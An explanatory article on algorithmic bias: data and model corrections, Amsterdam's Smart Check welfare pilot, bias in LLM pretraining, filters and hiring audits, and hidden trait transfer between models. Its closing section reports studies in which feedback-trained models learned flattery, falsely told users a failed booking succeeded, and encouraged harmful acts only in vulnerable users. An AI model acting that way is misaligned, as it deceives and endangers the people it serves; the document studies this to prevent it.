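The crudest way to weaken proxies is to delete them. Kamiran and Calders remove the protected attribute and the features most closely correlated with it, as a baseline for judging better methods. A less drastic approach keeps the part of each feature that is unrelated to the group. LTDD, one of the eight methods compared in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), does this by using linear regression to find and exclude the "biased components" of features.

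A developer can correct records by replacing each person's figure with its difference from their own group's average. If applicants in group A have lived at their current address for eight years on average and those in group B for four, then ten years in group A and six in group B both become +2. Calmon's *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* presents a method that searches for a transformation that reduces discrimination while limiting how much it distorts any individual's record and keeping the data useful. In tests that included real records of reoffending, the method reduced discrimination greatly and accuracy only slightly.

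Altering features comes last because it can throw away real information. A long stay at one address may be good evidence that someone will repay, and Ferrara warns that changing the data can destroy such legitimate patterns. The adjustment in the example also requires the bank to know every new applicant's group. Measuring the proxies first is worthwhile because removing them did much more good in the datasets where they were strong.

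### Correcting the model or its decisions instead

A developer can also leave the data unchanged and add a fairness constraint during training, which penalizes the algorithm for treating groups differently. For the officers who approved 80 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, the model with the smallest average squared error keeps the whole 30-point gap. With an added penalty of 0.05 times the gap, the best model has a gap of 20 points, and a penalty of 0.15 times the gap removes it. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* describes another design, in which a second model learns to predict the protected attribute from the first model's predictions, and training adjusts the first model to make that harder.

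According to Ferrara, methods used during training typically achieve the best balance between accuracy and fairness, because the algorithm works on both at once. But they require access to the training algorithm, which the buyer of a finished product rarely has. And if the labels are wrong, a high accuracy score only means that the model's outputs match the wrong labels.

Group thresholds are applied to a finished model, so they are quick to add and need no retraining. The bank could set a lower approval score for group B than for group A, chosen so that creditworthy people in both groups have the same chance of approval. But the bank has to know each applicant's group when it decides, and it can treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, which the law may not allow.

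Of the GitHub projects examined in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 44.8% corrected bias during training and 37.9% corrected the data. Resampling and fairness constraints each appeared in 20.7% of projects, and data transformation in 17.2%. These figures don't measure how well the methods worked. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) argues that researchers have paid less attention to data corrections than to the alternatives and lack standard tools for evaluating them.

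The available comparisons give little support for a single best method. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) added underrepresentation and label bias to training data and found that the performance of many leading methods varied widely. Two methods were stable under underrepresentation. One trains the model under a fairness constraint, and the other is the weighting method that assumes a well-meaning but biased labeller. *Evolved Sample Weights* concludes in its full title that the effectiveness of weights "depends on the fairness objective".

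A correction may also narrow the gap between groups by making results worse for all of them. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites a study of image systems in which this happened, and notes a lack of similar research on tables of records. Developers should therefore publish each group's results before and after a correction, as well as the gap between groups.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam reweighed the training data for Smart Check, a system for screening welfare applications, and then tried the system on real applicants. The city began designing it in 2019, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Normally, a caseworker screens each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find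 nothing wrong. Smart Check was supposed to take over the screening, flag fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of those it flagged. The city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions from the features so that staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that the label, "investigation worthy", was open to subjective interpretation.

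Amsterdam chose to equalise the "false positive share", meaning the proportion of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reviewed the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

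| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, in the second row, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be victims of a mistake. The difference is 70% in the third row, which is closer to the experience of an honest applicant. The last row shows the reverse, with flags wrong more often for Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

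The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists gave less weight to non-Western applicants labelled "investigation worthy" and more to Western applicants with that label. They did the reverse for applicants without it. This is the same adjustment as in the loan example, except that here the label is unfavourable. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

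The reweighing corrected only for nationality. Men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The city told journalists that it had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned before the pilot that reweighing might help migrants on average but still leave migrant women worse off, just as the women in group B remain at a disadvantage in the loan example.

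### The live pilot

The city went ahead in 2023 and ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. Its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives the dates as April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. An enforcement officer checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation. If it did, a second officer investigated, and someone from another department made the final decision.

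This time women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model was meant to flag fewer people than the caseworkers had, but it flagged more. It was also hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The cause of the reversed bias is unclear, but it ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' own bias. The officers decided which flags counted as mistakes, so their biases may also have affected the measurement.

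Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, roughly the rate in the first test. A 22% higher rate for women would be 18.3%, a difference of 3.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from just below zero to about 7 points, so the apparent bias could be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 25% of the men, the interval would run from about 1 to 10 points, and chance would be a less plausible explanation.

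Sources disagree on whether the city could compare the model directly with its staff. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the ordinary screening. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals. It could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results after reweighing differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding would explain. The totals covered sex, age, citizenship and parenthood separately, so they cannot be used to check de Zwart's warning about migrant women.

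### Why the city stopped

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a system with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and members of the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city abandoned the project in autumn 2024. It had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

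The Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had asked the city to stop in March 2022. It argued that checking every applicant by algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its earlier advice had persuaded the designers to drop age and several other variables, but it still objected to the experiment itself, as did de Zwart. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, asked whether the money would have been better spent on staff who talk to residents.

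Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, criticised the decision to stop the pilot because it meant returning to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. His objection is fair, but it does not justify using the model, which had shown no clear advantage over the caseworkers. The city's 2024 reply to a council motion, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, announces a better remedy, a pilot that adds random checks alongside those prompted by suspicion to find out how much bias affects enforcement. But the reply also says that the city does not ask for or record applicants' origin, to keep it from influencing decisions. Without that information, the random checks can reveal little about ethnic bias.

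The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still contains the claims made before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process does and selects applications better than staff do.

### Fixing the rules before a pilot

Amsterdam went into its pilot with two sensible questions, whether the model was unbiased and whether it was better than caseworkers. The published accounts mention no size of gap that would end the pilot, and no rule for an unclear result. The official in charge and the team could therefore look at the same findings and reach different conclusions. An organisation can avoid this by writing a plan before the first live application and publishing it. For a system like Smart Check, the plan should cover these points:

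- **Measures and groups.** The city should name its main fairness measure, the groups it will compare and at least a few combinations, such as migrant women. It should include groups that the correction did not target, because reweighing can move the harm to them.
- **A comparison with staff.** Caseworkers should screen the same applications without seeing the model's scores. Officers should then review what either of them flagged, without knowing which one did, along with a random sample of applications that neither flagged. Otherwise nobody will learn which errors both missed.
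- **The number of applications.** If the true rates of wrongful flags were 15% for men and 18.3% for women, the city would need about 2,000 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The pilot had fewer than 1,600 applicants in total.
- **The stopping rule.** Suppose the largest acceptable gap is 3 points. The city stops if the whole confidence interval lies beyond that limit, and expands the use of the model only if the whole interval lies within it. If the result is unclear, the model can continue to score applications, but staff should not act on the scores.
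- **The dates for checking.** If analysts test for a gap five times and stop at the first result that is significant at the 5% level, they will condemn a fair model about 14% of the time. They need a stricter level for each check, although an official should still be able to stop the pilot at once if it is seriously harming someone.
- **The alternative.** The plan should say who decides, what process will replace the model if it fails, and how the city will correct the known bias in that process.

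Calculating the confidence interval in advance can show that a pilot is too small to be useful. With 800 men and 800 women and a 15% rate of wrongful flags in both groups, the interval for the difference would extend 3.5 points either side of zero. This would exceed the 3-point limit even though the rates were equal, so the city would have to recruit more applicants, accept a larger gap or decide not to approve the model on this evidence.

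## Reducing bias in the text that language models learn from

Amsterdam could reweigh its welfare records because each one listed a person's nationality and a label. Developers cannot calculate such weights for pretraining text, because a web page about nursing, for example, belongs to no group and nobody has marked it as favourable or unfavourable. Instead, they usually remove some of the text, add new text, or train the model further after pretraining. Which of these works depends partly on when the model picks up its biases.

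### How a stereotype gets from text into a model

One of the simplest clues a language model can use is which words tend to appear together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures this by comparing how often two words share a sentence with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose that in a million sentences "she" appears in 100,000, "he" in 200,000 and "nurse" in 1,000. If "nurse" were unrelated to both pronouns, it would appear with "she" in about 100 sentences and with "he" in about 200. If the actual counts are 400 and 100, the PMI is +2 for "she" and −1 for "he". So "nurse" is associated with "she" even though "he" is twice as common overall.

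Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested whether real models follow such counts. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few words, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair, they calculated how much more strongly the stereotyped wording was associated with the group in a sample of the model's own pretraining text, and compared this with the model's preference between the two sentences. In two models with a billion parameters (internal weights), they found no correlation before training and a consistently positive one from step 2,000 onwards, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. This timing fits well with the explanation that the word counts cause the preference, although a correlation cannot prove it.

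### When the bias appears

The same researchers tested more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families whose developers publish checkpoints. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply within the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pretraining, when the model also made most of its gains in general language ability. The score then stayed roughly level through the rest of pretraining, training on demonstrations, preference training and a final stage of reinforcement learning, though some kinds of bias shifted slightly.

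Yahia and colleagues used activation patching to test whether post-training had changed anything inside the models. They added random noise to the internal representation of "Italy", which weakened the model's preference for "lazy". Then they copied back the undisturbed activity at one word and one layer of the network, and measured how much of the preference returned. In three families of models, the places where copying restored the preference were nearly the same before and after post-training. Copying activity from a pretrained model into its post-trained version also worked about as well as using the post-trained version's own activity. The strength of the preferences changed modestly and in no consistent direction. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

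Choosing different pretraining text made less difference than one might hope. The researchers compared 25 models that differed only in their data recipe, meaning the mixture of sources and the filters applied to them. Removing text from Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both of the benchmarks they used, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. They also looked at a quality filter that kept the 10% of documents a classifier rated highest:

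| Corpus | Change in CrowS-Pairs score | Change in StereoSet score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC | +3.70 points | +2.00 points |
| DCLM-Baseline | −1.85 points | +1.00 point |

The filter raised bias in one corpus and, on one benchmark, lowered it in another, but some of this may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of a smaller Pythia model that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The standard deviation of their CrowS-Pairs scores was 1.21 points, so the difference between two such models has a standard deviation of about 1.7. By this rough measure, the fall of 1.85 points could easily be due to chance, but the rise of 3.70 is less likely to be. Scores for single kinds of bias varied much more between seeds, by 19 points for physical appearance.

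A developer therefore cannot assume that a filter for "quality" makes a model fairer. It also doesn't make sense to train several copies with different random seeds and keep the one with the best score, because the seeds that scored best on one benchmark did not score best on the other.

### What the benchmark scores leave out

The revised version of CrowS-Pairs used here covers ten kinds of bias, including race, age and disability. StereoSet covers gender, race, religion and profession, and adds a meaningless option to each example to check that the model understands language. Both take little compute and work on partly trained models that cannot yet answer questions. Yahia and colleagues also tried a question-answering benchmark, but the early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer.

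The scores are much less useful for judging a finished product. A model could score the ideal 50% by choosing at random, or by preferring every stereotype about women and the opposite of every stereotype about religion. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 inventory by Blodgett and colleagues that found unstated assumptions in four bias benchmarks, and a 2025 comparison of three tasks that found negligible bias in benchmark answers but pronounced bias in advice on salary negotiations. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) notes that earlier research found only a limited correlation between results on sentence tests and results on practical tasks.

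Post-training can make the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise obvious tests of bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes work by Bai and colleagues in which GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard benchmarks and mostly refused to agree with stereotypes, but showed significant biases on indirect tests, the largest of which were about race.

### Tests of what models decide

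Dialect offers an indirect way to test for racial bias. Sociolinguists have long played people recordings in two dialects and asked them to describe the speakers. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method for language models. The models read texts in African American English or Standard American English, with no mention of race, and attached more negative traits and less prestigious jobs to the writers of African American English. The same models were comparatively positive when a prompt mentioned African Americans explicitly. This contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained with human feedback.

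Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning in the two dialects. The models scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. They rated the African American versions worse, and the gap grew when the models saw both tweets of a pair together. This matters for hiring, where a model may well rank candidates against each other. Naming the dialects in the prompt widened the gap further, contrary to what Hofmann's work would suggest, so post-training does not reliably suppress even the open form of the bias.

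In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) created pairs of fictitious résumés for about 6,000 real American job advertisements. The résumés in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. Fourteen models acted as hiring managers and answered yes or no to whether each applicant should get a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for only the white applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and for only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points.

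| Model | Released | White callback rate minus Black rate (points) | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 | No |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | No |

None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white applicants. Nine favoured Black applicants, or seven after correcting for the number of tests. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points. A gap of 3 points means 30 extra interviews per 1,000 applicants for one group. Gao and colleagues rightly regard a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

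The prompt in this test was very simple, and the names come from lists researchers have used for years, so newer models may recognise the test. More realistic prompts can produce larger gaps. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic context, and the gaps reached 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

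Keita and colleagues found that language models estimated higher salaries for men. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and the older GPT-3.5, estimated a salary for every version in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. For GPT-4o-mini as a recruiter, the difference was $899. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent.

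Part of the pay gap came from the wording. To imitate how people often describe male and female colleagues, the researchers used descriptions such as "technical lead" in the men's versions and "people manager" in the women's. When they gave both versions the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in four of eight cases. Male-coded descriptions raised it in all eight. An employer who deletes names from applications would therefore remove only some of the difference.

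These results are consistent with those on interviews, because a model can invite slightly more women and still suggest paying them less. An auditor therefore has to test the output that the organisation will use. *Beyond the Name* (2026) warns that audits which ask a model to choose between two résumés may pick up a preference for a position on the page. If the auditor always lists the white applicant first, a model that favours the first résumé will appear to favour white applicants. Auditors can remove most of this effect by running every pair in both orders and allowing a tie.

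### Filtering the text

The most obvious remedy is to delete offensive text before pretraining, and there is some evidence that it helps. Trhlik and colleagues tested it on BabyLMs, small models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by age 13. Training one takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a standard older model, so the researchers could repeat the training with different text.

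A classifier marked about 3.4% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. Removing them significantly reduced the model's bias score, an average of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and slightly harmed its language ability. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of harmless sentences. Language ability fell just as much, but the bias score fell less, so the benefit did not come merely from having less text. Having a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences politely reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting brought in the larger model's own biases.

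The trouble is that filters often mistake a mention of a group for an attack on it. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined four filters for pretraining text and three guardrails, which are models that block harmful prompts or answers once a chatbot is in use. They ran all seven on sentences from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. One of the filters, a list of sexual words associated with the company Shutterstock, rejects any text containing a listed word, whatever the context. It and the guardrails flagged these shares of sentences:

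| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The flagging rates for transgender people were about 1.5 to 1.8 times those for cisgender people. However, a list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often. The percentages are good evidence that the filters treat groups differently, but they do not show what share of all writing about transgender people is removed from training data, because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged.

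Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the text flagged by the filters and 91.3% of the text flagged by the guardrails. One sentence they would have kept described a film with "a blonde baby dyke and the African-American drag queen". The 88.5% is not an error rate for filters in general, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and two students are a narrow panel. The students agreed with each other 85% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. They also recommended keeping some advertisements for escorts so that sex workers would not vanish from the data, but many developers would delete those advertisements.

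Filters can remove dialects as well as subjects. Haq and Saldías cite research by Deas and colleagues showing that automatic filters for quality and toxicity disproportionately discard African American Language, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections. A model trained on so little of a dialect has few examples that counter stereotypes about the people who speak it.

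The BabyLM result is a reason to keep filtering out abuse, but to replace word lists with a classifier that evaluates whole sentences. Before deleting anything, developers should compare the filter's flag rates between groups and have members of the affected groups read a random sample of the text it flags. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing those rates with the filter.

### Adding the missing sentences

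Counterfactual data augmentation keeps the original text and adds copies with the gender reversed. For example, it adds "The nurse said he was tired" to a text that contains "The nurse said she was tired". In the earlier example, copying every gendered sentence this way would leave "nurse" in 500 sentences with "she" and 500 with "he". Each pronoun would appear in 300,000 sentences overall, so both would have the same PMI with "nurse".

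Trhlik and colleagues applied this to the BabyLM text, where male words were twice as common as female ones. The copies made the corpus 59% larger, so any improvement might have come simply from repetition. To check this, they trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated unchanged. Both models learned language more slowly at first. The model trained with the swapped copies ended up clearly less biased than one trained on the original text, while plain duplication reduced bias only a little. Repeating the experiment with four random seeds gave similar results.

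A more elaborate method, in which a separate model rewrote the corpus by changing references to sex and ethnicity at random, cut the bias score further and slightly improved language ability. The models trained in these experiments all fill in missing words, as BERT does, and cannot hold a conversation. The experiments show that rebalancing text can change what a model learns in pretraining, but they do not show that it would change a large chatbot's hiring decisions.

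Swapping words mechanically also creates odd text. "She gave birth in March" becomes a sentence about a man, and a biography of a queen turns into false history. According to Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, such text drifts away from ordinary language and damages the model's fluency. Their method has four steps:

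1. Swap the gendered words as usual.
2. Have a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rephrase the result with more context so that it reads naturally.
3. Discard the sentences, for example the worst 30%, whose meaning the smaller model is most uncertain about.
4. Train the smaller model further on the rest.

In tests on five models, this method reduced gender bias more effectively than plain swapping and preserved fluency. The largest model had about a billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the models companies now use. The method also depends on text written by another model, which can carry its own biases.

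### When one model writes another's training data

Developers increasingly train models on text from other models, because it is cheap and they can specify exactly what they need. Checking this text for prejudice may not be enough to make it safe. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, which *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises and extends. Cloud's team instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then trained a "student" copy of the same model on the numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful tendencies passed to students in the same way.

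Gisler and colleagues found the effect in ordinary prose. A teacher model with a strong preference for dolphins paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects, and strict checks removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The student model's preference for dolphins was still 19 points higher than that of a student trained by a neutral teacher. The difference was 18 points even when every sentence insulted dolphins. The effect was weaker for eagles, small for elephants and wolves, and not significant for owls.

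*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes even the numbers it writes. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers shifts its own activity in the same direction and acquires the preference. The transfer usually fails between different models because they represent the same idea in different directions. Traits that do not correspond to a single clear direction did not pass to the student either.

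Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect only with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. In one case, a student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction named the wolf in 50% of answers when that instruction was present and 13% when it was missing, compared with 9% for an untrained model. These conditions make the effect fragile, but not necessarily rare, since LoRA is a common way to adapt a model.

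In *Beyond Owls*, the follow-up most relevant to discrimination, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student model on number sequences from that teacher. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's. Replying in French is harmless, but the experiment shows that a model can pass on a rule for treating women differently through data that mention neither women nor the treatment. The amount of transfer varied considerably with the training method.

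Inspecting the data gives limited protection. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) report that none of the defences tested in earlier work reliably found or removed such a bias, even when the defender knew what to look for. Their own method compares the suspect text with clean answers to the same prompts and looks for the topic that best matches the difference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the text and 0.46 when they did not. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that found and blocked the transfer of animal preferences without harming the student model's performance, but nobody seems to have shown that it works for prejudice.

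As Gisler and colleagues suggest, developers should therefore record which model wrote each piece of training text and test that model for bias before using its output. If the model being trained (the student) starts from the same base model as the one that wrote the text (the teacher), it is also worth training a second student on text from a neutral teacher and comparing the two. The student needs its own test in any case, because it can be biased even if its teacher is not. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), students trained to imitate a model corrected for bias often relied on misleading correlations more than their teacher did.

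### Whether debiasing has to happen in pretraining

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. The post-training they studied was meant to make models helpful and well-behaved in general, and it left the models' preferences between sentences largely unchanged. They did not test post-training designed to remove bias, and none of their models had more than 13 billion parameters. A model may also continue to assign a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence without the stereotype affecting its answers to questions.

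The résumé tests suggest that models' behaviour can change a great deal. Gao and colleagues think newer post-training probably reversed the gap in callbacks after 2023. This is plausible, because ordinary web text is unlikely to teach a model to favour Black applicants. But companies also changed their pretraining data, model sizes and much else over the same years, and the audit includes only one model from 2023, so it cannot separate the effects of these changes.

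Kondapally and colleagues provide cleaner evidence, since they changed only the post-training. They took a model's scores for tweets in standard English and trained it to give the same scores to the African American English versions. For Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced bias on five traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the tweets were presented one at a time. When the two versions were presented side by side, the improvement was not consistent across traits. So post-training can reduce bias in decisions, but the benefit may not carry over to a slightly different task.

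Post-training can also add bias. Mire and colleagues, cited by Haq and Saldías, found that the reward models developers use to score answers are on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language, and often score the standard version higher. A developer who relies on these scores will train the model to avoid the dialect, however carefully the pretraining text was balanced.

A company that pretrains its own model can filter and rebalance the text. It should also test early checkpoints, because most of the bias on these benchmarks appeared in the first tenth of pretraining. Most organisations start with a finished model and can only adapt it. They should train it on matched examples in the format it will be used with, then test it on different examples. If the model will rank people, the training examples should be side-by-side comparisons.

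Such a test avoids most of the difficulty of obtaining sensitive data, because the applicants are fictitious and the auditor assigns each one to a group. If a model gives different answers in about 6% of pairs, as GPT-3.5-turbo did, roughly 2,200 pairs are enough to measure the gap to within 1 percentage point. The employer still has to check the results for real applicants, whose career gaps, schools and writing styles differ in more ways than a matched pair can show.

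## Preventing models from learning to manipulate

A language model can learn to manipulate people from their ratings of its answers, from training meant to make it persuasive, or from propaganda in its pretraining text. The ratings need the most attention, because a model can learn to manipulate from them even if no developer wants it to.

### How a mild preference grows

Suppose a user writes, "I think antibiotics will cure my flu." They won't, because flu is viral. Before preference training, the model corrects the user in 80% of its answers and agrees in the rest. Raters who compare the two kinds of answer pick the one that agrees 60% of the time, perhaps because it sounds kinder.

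The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much raters would like them. In the usual method, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first answer. Since raters prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time, agreement scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the idealised version that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A larger β means that training pushes harder towards high scores. The odds of agreement start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and are multiplied by 1.5 each time β rises by 1.

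| β | Odds of agreeing | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no preference training) | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.375 | 27% |
| 5 | 1.90 | 65% |
| 10 | 14.4 | 94% |

Strong training turned a 60% preference among raters into agreement in 94% of answers. But if the model had agreed in only 0.1% of answers before training, it would still agree in less than 1% at β = 5, so this kind of training does less damage to a model that reliably states the facts.

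The same paper tested whether real reward models tend to score agreement higher. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, the researchers had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating more replies and keeping the one with the highest score made the final answer more likely to agree with the user on those questions, and more likely to correct the user on the rest. Preference training can therefore reduce or increase flattery, depending on what the raters rewarded.

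### Training on simulated users

Training a model to win approval can produce behavior much worse than flattery, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose makers had already trained it to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

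In one setting, the user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them, so it learned to encourage the harmful behaviour. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behaviour.

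The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them. Targeting them earns more approval than being honest with everyone. For example, if the 2% approve of 90% of encouraging replies and 30% of honest ones, while everyone else approves of 10% and 80%, a model that is honest with everyone gets approval for 79% of its replies, and a model that encourages only the 2% gets approval for 80.2%.

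| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Is honest with everyone | 79.0% |
| Encourages the 2% and is honest with the rest | 80.2% |

The gain from targeting is only 1.2 points, but targeting doesn't lower approval among the other users, so training still reinforces it. A developer watching average approval would see a small improvement.

In this laboratory demonstration, the researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, and they concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiments show what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how many real people rate answers this way.

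### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached the public within months. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company had decided to change the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

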